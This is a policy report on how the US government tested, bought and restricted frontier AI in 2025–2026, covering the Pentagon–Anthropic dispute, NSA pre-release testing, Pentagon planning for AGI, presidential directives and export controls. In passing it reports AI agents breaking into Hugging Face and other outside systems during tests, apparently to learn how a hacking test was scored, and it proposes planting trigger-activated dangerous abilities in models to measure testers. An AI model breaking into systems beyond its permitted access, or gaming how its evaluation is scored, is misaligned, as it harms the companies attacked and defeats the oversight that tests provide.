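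Anthropic argued that its models were not yet reliable enough to select and kill targets without a person involved. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy large amounts of data on people's movements and browsing, and AI can now combine it into a detailed profile of almost anyone, so "any lawful use" allows more surveillance than it seems to.

The argument over weapons is partly about whether Claude identifies targets reliably enough under battlefield conditions. A department with strong testers could measure Claude's error rate and compare it with that of human crews. If the department had published even a summary of such a test, Anthropic would have had to answer it. Without one, outsiders heard Anthropic say that Claude wasn't good enough and the department insist on the right to use it anyway. No test could settle the argument over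 surveillance, which is about what the law should allow.

The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of certain government work. Congress created such powers mainly to stop foreign adversaries from tampering with equipment the government buys. The department used two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

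The majority's concern is real, but it applies to other companies too. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX can also retrain their models, change their models' instructions, or stop serving a customer. A buyer with good testers could keep a fixed version of a model on its own computers and check each update before accepting it. Without good testers, a buyer has to trust the supplier or exclude it. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it lost a supplier whose models were already on its classified networks. It also gained little leverage, because $200 million was small compared with what Anthropic earned from businesses.

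The government continued to rely on Anthropic for information after the designation. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published in Axios, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, is part of the Department of Defense. The department was therefore getting warnings about risks to the country's secrets from a company it had labeled a threat.

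Congress could set the limits itself rather than leave them to either side. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin and a bipartisan group in the House introduced bills that would write restrictions like Anthropic's into law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower measure that would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

### Testing by the NSA

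An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary program for checking the security risks of advanced models before release. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence on government, the government gets 30 days with a model instead of the 90 in an earlier draft. The group attributes the change to industry pressure.

The NSA soon wanted access to "all" AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not name the participating companies. *Tim Kosiba* (Bennet, 2026) identifies the deputy director and describes talks with developers about testing. In December, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He named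 neither his sources nor the models. If he is right, companies have found it hard to refuse the voluntary program.

VandeHei also wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. That is plausible for hacking and code-breaking, but less so for other dangers. The Energy Department's laboratories know far more about nuclear weapons, and code-breakers have no special insight into whether a model is hiding its aims.

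In the encryption episode, the agency's mathematicians could presumably understand the companies' findings and judge how serious they were. But the government learned of the work from the companies, and when it asked them to pause, VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them did. Even with access to finished models, the agency might not have been able to tell, because it would have needed to see what the companies' researchers were working on.

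The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. When a model finds a flaw in software used both in the US and abroad, the agency may want to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. Because the agency works in secret, companies and the public can't tell whether a rejection was careful or arbitrary.

The agency could have its skill measured without revealing its methods. A laboratory could train a copy of a model to show a dangerous ability only after a certain phrase, then give it to the testers along with several normal copies. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden ability. If testers catch half of the dangerous models, a model that passes still has about a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. If they catch nine in ten, the chance falls to about 1 percent. A pass therefore deserves little weight when the testers'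 catch rate is unknown.

The NSA could also publish how many models it tested, how many days it had with each, and how many serious problems it found that the developer hadn't reported. The last number matters most, because if it stays at zero for years, either the companies are very thorough or the agency is only confirming what they tell it.

### Borrowed experts and testing institutes

In June 2026, the government created a reserve of outside experts whom agencies can call on when needed. A reserve can avoid the pay gap because members keep their jobs, and agencies can avoid the wait for clearances by clearing people in advance. But many of the people who know most about frontier models work for, or own stock in, the companies that make them. An OpenAI engineer, for example, has a conflict of interest when evaluating a model from either OpenAI or a competitor such as Anthropic. Professors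 have fewer conflicts but may never have seen how a frontier laboratory trains its models.

JASON has long worked as a reserve of this kind, and its brilliant, independent members still misjudged where general-purpose AI would come from. An agency that calls on the new reserve should therefore ask several members the same question separately and record their answers, so it can learn whose judgment to trust. The reserve will have worked if its members can start within days, stay out of decisions about their own employers and sometimes tell an agency that a company is wrong.

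Secondments, in which someone works temporarily for another organization, can go in either direction. A government tester who spends six months at a laboratory learns how its staff build and check models, which is hard to learn from documents. A company engineer who joins an agency can be useful immediately but may also bring the employer's assumptions. A secondment program is working if the testers sent to laboratories return and begin finding problems that their colleagues had missed. If most of them stay at the laboratories, the government has paid to train the companies' staff.

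A permanent testing institute can build up its own tests and experience over years. CAISI has begun to do this, but its independence is now in question. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News cited two unnamed former officials who said CAISI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office.

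Supporters of closer ties think they could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both, and its testing can't do much good if nobody at the White House pays attention to the results. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. The center's most prominent published evaluations have been of Chinese models, so they don't show whether it would publish bad news about an American company.

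It would be fairly easy to find out whether the center is independent. It could commit to a publication date for each evaluation, release an unclassified summary whenever the details are secret, and let outside researchers repeat some of its tests. If it then reported a serious flaw in an American model shortly before a major release, and its staff kept their jobs and their budget, that would be better evidence of independence than its place on an organization chart.

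## Why defense and intelligence organizations are slow to act

Better testing helps only if someone acts on the results. Most of the national security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey expected AGI within a decade, yet they said the government wasn't preparing for it. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the biggest gaps in defenses against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response, the most common answer. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said of the people in charge, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan."

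An institution can employ people who expect AGI and still have no plan for it. The political scientist Graham Allison offered a general explanation in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that a government is a group of organizations rather than a single actor with one set of beliefs. The organizations mostly follow routines, and the officials who run them bargain over the rest. Soviet leaders wanted to get missiles into Cuba secretly, but the crews laid out the launch sites as they did at home and didn't camouflage them, so American analysts recognized the sites in photographs. Likewise, an analyst's belief that AGI is coming changes little at the Pentagon until someone writes it into a budget, a requirement or a job description.

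### Budgets and requirements

Suppose an official decides in December 2026 that the Pentagon needs a new program to prepare for AGI. The budget request for fiscal 2028 is nearly finished by then, because it goes to Congress early in 2027. The program would normally have to wait for fiscal 2029, which begins 22 months later, in October 2028. AI companies will have replaced their best models several times by that date. The department can move money between programs sooner, but it needs Congress's approval for large sums, and another program has to lose the money.

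Congress also sets slow deadlines. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. By contrast, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its purchasing so that it could bring in the most advanced models quickly. If the Pentagon meets these deadlines, it will have its new purchasing rules about eight months before it has a standard way to assess the models it buys.

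Requirements for new weapons are another cause of delay. Before the armed forces buy a major weapon, someone has to describe the threat it will meet and what it must be able to do. This works well for a Chinese missile of known range and speed, because engineers can calculate how fast an interceptor has to fly. No intelligence agency can supply such figures for an AGI that doesn't exist yet, so it is harder to get money to defend against AGI than against weapons that agencies have already observed.

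The rules for assessing AI models also focus on systems already in wide use. Congress defined a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year in the Defense Department, and it excluded systems still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people. The Pentagon might not have to assess a model that a dozen specialists use to plan cyberattacks, even though it would have to assess a chatbot that 500 clerks use for travel forms.

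### Ownership and secrecy

AGI could affect cyber operations, intelligence, nuclear forces and the budget, so each office can reasonably regard it as someone else's job. The Pentagon's AI office is the obvious office to take responsibility, but in August 2025 it stopped reporting to the deputy secretary. Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense (2025) that the force would take such a move to mean "This isn't a priority," whatever the intent. Michael Horowitz also thought it was a step backward. Both were worried about getting today's AI to the troops, but the office's loss of standing will also make it harder to get the armed services to think about AGI.

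The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office but said the office's mission was the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), so the new name hasn't settled who is responsible for preparing for AGI. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would put the AI chief in charge of preparing the department, which suggests that the House member who proposed it thought nobody clearly had that job.

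Secrecy makes it harder for experts on the technology to inform decision-makers. Many of the scientists who know most about frontier models have no security clearance, so officials can't tell them what the government has learned about China or which weapons it is counting on. These scientists can give general warnings, but they can't say which secret programs are affected. Warnings written inside the government may have very few readers. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official quoted by The New York Times (2025), recalled that some studies from the Pentagon's long-range analysis office "went to only one or two consumers". A study could have no effect if those readers changed jobs or were busy that week.

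### What gets people promoted

Senior officers usually hold a post for two or three years. Suppose that a general takes $50 million from the spare parts budget in 2026 to prepare for an AGI that arrives in 2032. If the general is right, the second or third officer to hold the post afterward will benefit, but the shortage of spare parts will appear almost immediately. One respondent to the survey wrote that the military's "risk tolerance is almost zero for programmatic failure", and another blamed "a culture that confuses caution with control".

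Fear of blame can also make analysts exaggerate a threat they are responsible for tracking, such as Chinese missiles. But if nobody is responsible for tracking AGI, nobody in particular will be blamed for missing it.

Scholars of military innovation disagree about how armed forces overcome such incentives. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), emphasized pressure from civilians who see a threat coming. In the late 1930s, British ministers pushed the Royal Air Force, which preferred bombers, to buy more of the fighters it would need in the Battle of Britain. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), thought outsiders mattered less than senior officers who made it possible for others to build careers on a new way of fighting. Admiral William Moffett did this for American naval aviation. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators, so a young officer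 could specialize in flying and still hope to become an admiral. Such officers took most of a generation to reach the highest ranks.

Posen's theory implies that the Pentagon will prepare for AGI if Congress or the White House keeps pushing it to, but Rosen's implies that pushing won't achieve much until an officer can spend three years on the subject and get promoted for it. At the moment, the department rewards the adoption of AI tools, which is easier to measure than the number of crises that a contingency plan will prevent. Its chatbot site, GenAI.mil, passed a million users within two months of its launch, according to ExecutiveGov. In testimony to a House subcommittee in May, Stanley (2026), who heads the AI office, said that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to over three million users.

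GenAI.mil's growth also shows that bureaucracy alone doesn't explain the lack of planning. The Pentagon moved quickly when the secretary wanted something, companies had it ready to sell, and the results were easy to count. None of these conditions applies to preparing for AGI. The survey comments about risk tolerance and culture answered a question about integrating AI into the military, so they are better evidence of slow adoption than of slow planning. Faster purchasing would address many of the respondents' complaints but could still leave the department without a plan for AGI.

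### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon did have an office for questions too distant for everyone else, the Office of Net Assessment, which the Nixon administration set up in 1973 to look 20 to 30 years ahead. Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015. A net assessment compares the strengths and weaknesses of both sides rather than only counting the enemy's weapons. CNAS (2025) credits the office with anticipating China's military challenge decades early. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, or about one dollar in every 40,000 the Pentagon spends.

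On March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office closed. He told the department to give the office's civilians other jobs, send its officers back to their services and cancel its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). A spokesman said this would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges". Five weeks earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley had written to Hegseth that he was concerned the office was wasting money and "not performing its mission". Grassley asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007.

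Grassley's question was fair. The New York Times noted that the office often took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon avoided, and that its work sometimes had no tangible or immediate results. An auditor would have trouble telling such an office from one that was wasting money, especially when much of its work was secret. But an office that had to show results every year would soon stop studying anything 20 years away. Yang (2025) argued in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the closure would turn the Pentagon toward short-term priorities and make it more likely to misjudge China.

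Hegseth had also asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild the office around his own priorities. He restored it in October 2025 with a lower rank and a smaller budget. The reasons he and Grassley gave had nothing to do with AI, so the episode is not evidence that Hegseth rejected forecasts of AGI. But for seven months, while AI companies were releasing much better models, the Pentagon lacked the office most likely to ask what such models would mean in 2040.

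### The AI Futures Steering Committee

During those months Congress began to make a different body responsible for the question. *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced on July 31, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. A revised version became section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense act on December 18. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the text in its entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

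| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| First duty | Analyze the path toward AGI | Write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI |
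| Money | Consider loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments | Estimate needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Also technical guardrails, and an assessment of people's ability to override AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds and the final drafters both required the committee to be established by April 1, 2026, to report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and to end on December 31, 2027.

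The change of name came with a change in substance. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version of the defense act also defined AGI and that the final one does not. This spares the committee's members an argument about what counts as AGI. But what counts as AI "more advanced than any existing" system changes as new systems are released. Models that fit the description in December 2025 are now on sale, and a committee that always plans for the next system may never have to say whether the department is ready for the current one.

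The law names thirteen members of the committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs run it together. The others include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the AI chief, and the under secretaries for purchasing, research, intelligence and the budget. Rosen would want these people because they influence spending and promotions. But the law leaves out the under secretary for policy, whose office drafts defense strategy, and doesn't guarantee a seat to any scientist from outside the department, though Hegseth can add members.

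The members also have to forecast AI's progress, judge how close rivals are to AGI, work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, write a strategy for adopting it and find defenses against an enemy's use of it. Congress gave them no dedicated staff or budget for this. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the members might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Four two-hour meetings would total eight hours, so subordinates will presumably do most of the work. Basumallik and colleagues fear that these subordinates will lack the authority to settle hard disagreements, and will put them off and write something that satisfies Congress. But they add that similar committees have spurred the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems.

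At least one senator has proposed work for the committee. In a March letter to Hegseth, released in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks wrote that DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community. He suggested that the committee study whether AI could speed up AI research enough to give one country an enduring lead, and how the Pentagon would know if China was close to that. He thought the members could also tell the intelligence agencies which questions mattered most. He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, which would have been by early May.

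The report is due in eight weeks. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the committee had met or even been set up, and none seems to have appeared since. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the members may have been at work since spring.

### Telling prudence from inertia

Institutions have good reasons to be slow when forecasts conflict. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a program called Strategic Computing, partly because Japan had announced that it would build intelligent computers. DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years and didn't get the machine intelligence it had hoped for, and neither did Japan. Reorganizing an army around either country's plans would have been an expensive mistake. Officials today have heard serious people predict AGI as early as 2027 and as late as the late 2040s. One respondent to the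 survey complained that leaders had already "focused too much on the risk".

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if there will be time to act once it comes. Suppose officials can expect six months' warning of AGI. They can safely put off a contingency plan that takes three months to write, but if they put off a program that needs new money, which takes 22 months to get, they are in effect deciding to do without it. A cautious department would therefore start early on cheap measures that take a long time, such as getting security clearances for outside scientists, and hold off on expensive measures it might regret.

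Prudence and inertia usually look alike to an outsider because neither produces a new program. An official who has a good reason to wait can document what evidence would justify acting, who is watching for it and when the department will revisit the question. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, an office that had been waiting for signs of dangerous autonomy should have reopened the question that month, even if it then decided to keep waiting. An office that wouldn't plan in 2021 because AGI was decades away, and won't plan now because the term is too vague, is probably just looking for reasons not to plan.

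The Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part of the committee's report, so outsiders will be able to check it. The members could reasonably recommend doing very little for now if they name the test results or foreign developments that would change their minds and the office that would respond. Thirty recommendations with no responsible office or cost estimate would be a worse sign. The armed services will put together their fiscal 2029 budgets in the first half of 2027. A proposal with a cost estimate could still get into those budgets, but one without an estimate will probably have to wait for fiscal 2030, which begins in October 2029.

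## How these beliefs have shaped American policy

A president can change policy much faster than the Pentagon can move money to a new problem, which takes years. Over eleven days in June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order on testing frontier models, a memorandum on how defense and intelligence agencies should use AI, and a directive that led a company to switch off its two most powerful models worldwide. By December, six companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors.

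None of the main presidential directives mentions AGI. Only Congress has told the Pentagon to plan for AGI by name, in the law that set up the AI Futures Steering Committee. But the directives do order agencies to test for dangers, which shows that the White House thought those dangers were possible.

### NSM-25 and its replacement

In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, presented the first of these directives as the nation's "first-ever strategy" for using AI in national security and managing its risks, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, acknowledges that nobody can predict technology with certainty, but says that the causes of recent progress, such as better algorithms, better chips and more investment, "show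 little sign of abating". It concludes that AI might keep getting more powerful and more general. This argument is much like Aschenbrenner's, except that it gives no date.

They then gave agencies work that made sense only if the argument was right. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was to check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also to check whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models, though few models could do much on their own in 2024.

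President Trump left NSM-25 in force for more than sixteen months. On June 5, 2026, he replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes NSM-25's companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
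|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Agencies act with "responsible speed" and list their high-impact uses every year | Agencies get the most advanced models "without delay" and remove "unnecessary barriers" |
| Testing | Commerce tests companies' models before release if they agree; the NSA and the Energy Department run classified tests | The Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence write standard tests for national security AI within 120 days |
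| Human control | A human stays "in the loop" for the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons; agencies guard against overreliance on AI | Systems must be steerable and controllable, and commanders stay accountable; no mention of nuclear weapons |
| Autonomous weapons | An existing Pentagon directive covers them | The Pentagon updates that directive within 90 days and reviews it every year |
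| Dependence on companies | Agencies promote competition among suppliers | Agencies use several suppliers, none of which may disable or materially change a system without government approval |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 blames NSM-25 for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The Pentagon had come to depend on Anthropic, but because of how agencies bought AI. NSM-25 had told agencies to encourage competition and simplify bidding for companies without experienced contracting teams.

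The new rule about changes to a system protects the armed forces from a supplier that objects halfway through an operation, but it could also delay repairs. Suppose a company discovers that spies could trick its model into revealing secrets. Officials could approve the fix the same day with hardly any testing, or test it for a month while the armed forces either keep using the flawed version or go without the model.

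On surveillance, NSPM-11 adopts the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic. It forbids surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", whereas Anthropic had wanted limits on surveillance that the law allows.

Some of the rules that disappeared had not worked very well. The 2024 framework barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI without warning readers. That rule was apparently still in force in spring 2026, when a report written with a chatbot's help nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The public text of NSPM-11 has no such rule, though a classified annex was due in September.

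Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the new memorandum, NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a turn from caution to speed, and the privacy group EPIC complained of lost protections in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), saw the administration becoming more careful and pointed to the memorandum's passages on testing. These readers used different baselines. NSPM-11 has fewer limits than NSM-25, but it takes testing more seriously than the Pentagon's January strategy, in which Hegseth seemed to treat testing as an obstacle.

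All four views of advanced AI appear in NSPM-11. Trump promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", which is what people who see AGI as a prize want. He tells agencies to adopt AI faster. He also wants systems to have "steerability", defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. The memorandum's annual reviews and reserve of outside experts would suit people who want to prepare for several futures.

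The memorandum's deadlines are better evidence of what mattered than its wording, which could easily include a phrase for each of the fifteen senior officials who received it. Agencies had until October 3 to update their purchasing and submit standard tests. Research on making AI steerable and controllable is listed as a priority but has no deadline.

### The June 2 executive order

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump had signed an order about the models that companies release to everyone else, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary process:

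1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems early.

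Trump's order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. Commerce already had a voluntary program, and in May Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The order was new in giving an intelligence agency the leading role. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, called this a significant choice and warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary steps.

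The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although NSM-25 had asked for tests of both. The focus on hacking is probably a response to Anthropic's Mythos, which had turned out to be extremely good at finding software flaws. Klare also cites a former defense official's warning that China might be closer to having a similar model than many policymakers hoped.

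The companies fought over the length of the review. The draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. If a company releases a major model every three months, a 90-day review could make each model a generation old by the time it is released. A 30-day review would take up a third of the time between releases, and a 14-day review about a sixth.

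Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on May 21. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and his former AI czar, David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). His stated reason was that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead (PBS, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

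### The June 12 directive

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of the same model with more safeguards. The requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

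According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials feared that someone could "jailbreak" Fable (get around its safeguards) and use it for hacking.

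Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak it had seen was narrow and had found only minor, known flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in saying so, but by its account the government had offered only verbal evidence.

It is still unclear who assessed the danger. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this at a House hearing in July. He said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that no other departments had reviewed it or had to. When members asked about his bureau's own analysis, he said that CAISI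 makes such assessments, but he did not say that CAISI had found Fable dangerous.

The legal theory was new, because the department had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

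The controls lasted eighteen days. On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted partners, made up of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce therefore seems to have cut some agencies off from one of the best models only a week after Trump told agencies to get such models without delay. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls but kept the right to bring them back. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing its models, and report malicious use (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

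OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they didn't follow the path in the June order. Participation was still voluntary, but declining had become much riskier.

### The July break-ins and the accord

The next crisis was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their hacking test was scored. The break-in didn't involve a foreign spy or a jailbreak. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar cases at Meta and Google.

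The government's June measures did not fit these incidents. Trump's executive order tells the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Export controls restrict what foreigners can get, but no foreigner had asked for anything. The government had taken a model off the market because someone might misuse it, yet it seems to have issued no such order after models attacked companies.

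The administration's main public response came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. On September 29, the day the administration renamed AI "Super Intelligence", Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The second promise covers what had gone wrong in July. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

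The accord had no dates. Trump then set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and on December 3 it agreed on a timetable with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By December 31, each company will form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for the technical controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

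The auditors will apparently start a month before the standards are due, and the companies will write those standards. Accountants, by contrast, audit a company's books against rules that other people wrote. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, thinks securities law still gives audits and reports to boards legal force. He has a point about companies with public shareholders, who can sue if executives mislead them about a risk. But securities law protects investors, and a company that bears the damage when someone else's test goes wrong, like Hugging Face, may not be one.

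Congress may go further. The newsletter Transformer reported on December 4 that members had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of them yet law. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

### What drove each step

Preparing for dangers that haven't appeared yet suggests that officials are acting on a forecast more than on experience. By this standard, NSM-25 owes the most to beliefs about where AI was heading. It called for tests of autonomous AI almost two years before the July break-ins, at a time when Buchanan was advising the White House on AI. Still, a 2023 executive order had already required such a memorandum, and NSM-25 also cited the risk of "losing ground to strategic competitors". Expectations of AGI probably influenced what went into NSM-25 more than the decision to write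 it.

In 2026 policy mostly followed events. The June 2 order covers hacking, which Mythos had just shown it could do, and leaves out dangers that were still hypothetical. If a changed view of AGI had driven the order, it would probably have included a threshold for AI that can do AI research or work for weeks without supervision. Lobbying is the best explanation for the order's limits, because the lobbying calls came just before Trump postponed it, and the review shrank from 90 days to 30. Trump's worry about America's edge also gave him his own reason to limit the order, so it is hard to tell how much the callers changed his mind rather than reminded him of what he already thought.

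The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic largely explains NSPM-11's supplier rules, which match it closely. The rest of the memorandum mostly continues a push to adopt AI that began well before Mythos.

The June 12 directive is the hardest to explain. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, hacking ability alone can't be the reason, because officials left GPT-5.5 on sale. Spite is possible, given the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, but the two companies' responses to government requests explain their different treatment at least as well. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. OpenAI went along with a similar request about GPT-5.6 and received no directive. Commercial rivalry is a weaker explanation, even if Jassy did call, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

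The accord followed the break-ins and a change in public mood. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, and Kupor told Curi that the administration had to show Americans it took their anxieties seriously. His colleagues disagreed about how to do that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael feared that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Both groups could accept voluntary audits, and Michael is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees them.

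Rivalry with China explains less of American policy than officials' language suggests. It was just as intense in July 2025, when the White House wanted to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", so it can't by itself explain the change in 2026. But the rivalry, which Kupor expressed as "We need to win", helps explain why each step stopped short of a binding rule for the whole industry.

Demonstrations also change beliefs, so their effects on policy are hard to separate. On June 30, the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, Sobhan reported. A CIA director would probably not have said that about the chatbots of 2023. But Ratcliffe was talking about what existing models could do, and an official can be alarmed by Mythos without expecting AGI.

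Older forecasts may have mattered less visibly. In October 2024, long before Mythos existed, Biden's NSM-25 gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests of whether AI could help hackers. When Trump wanted such tests in June 2026, he turned to the same agency, three days before he rescinded NSM-25. If the NSA had met the 120-day deadline, it had more than fifteen months of practice by then.

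## How NATO and allied governments assess frontier AI

When Anthropic switched off its two best models in June on the US government's orders, its customers in allied countries lost them too. No American ally has a frontier AI company of its own (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google). Allied officials therefore have to ask who will let them use frontier AI as well as how powerful it will become. Most of what they have published is about adopting it, although Britain has also spent three years studying its risks.

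### NATO's strategy and its scientists

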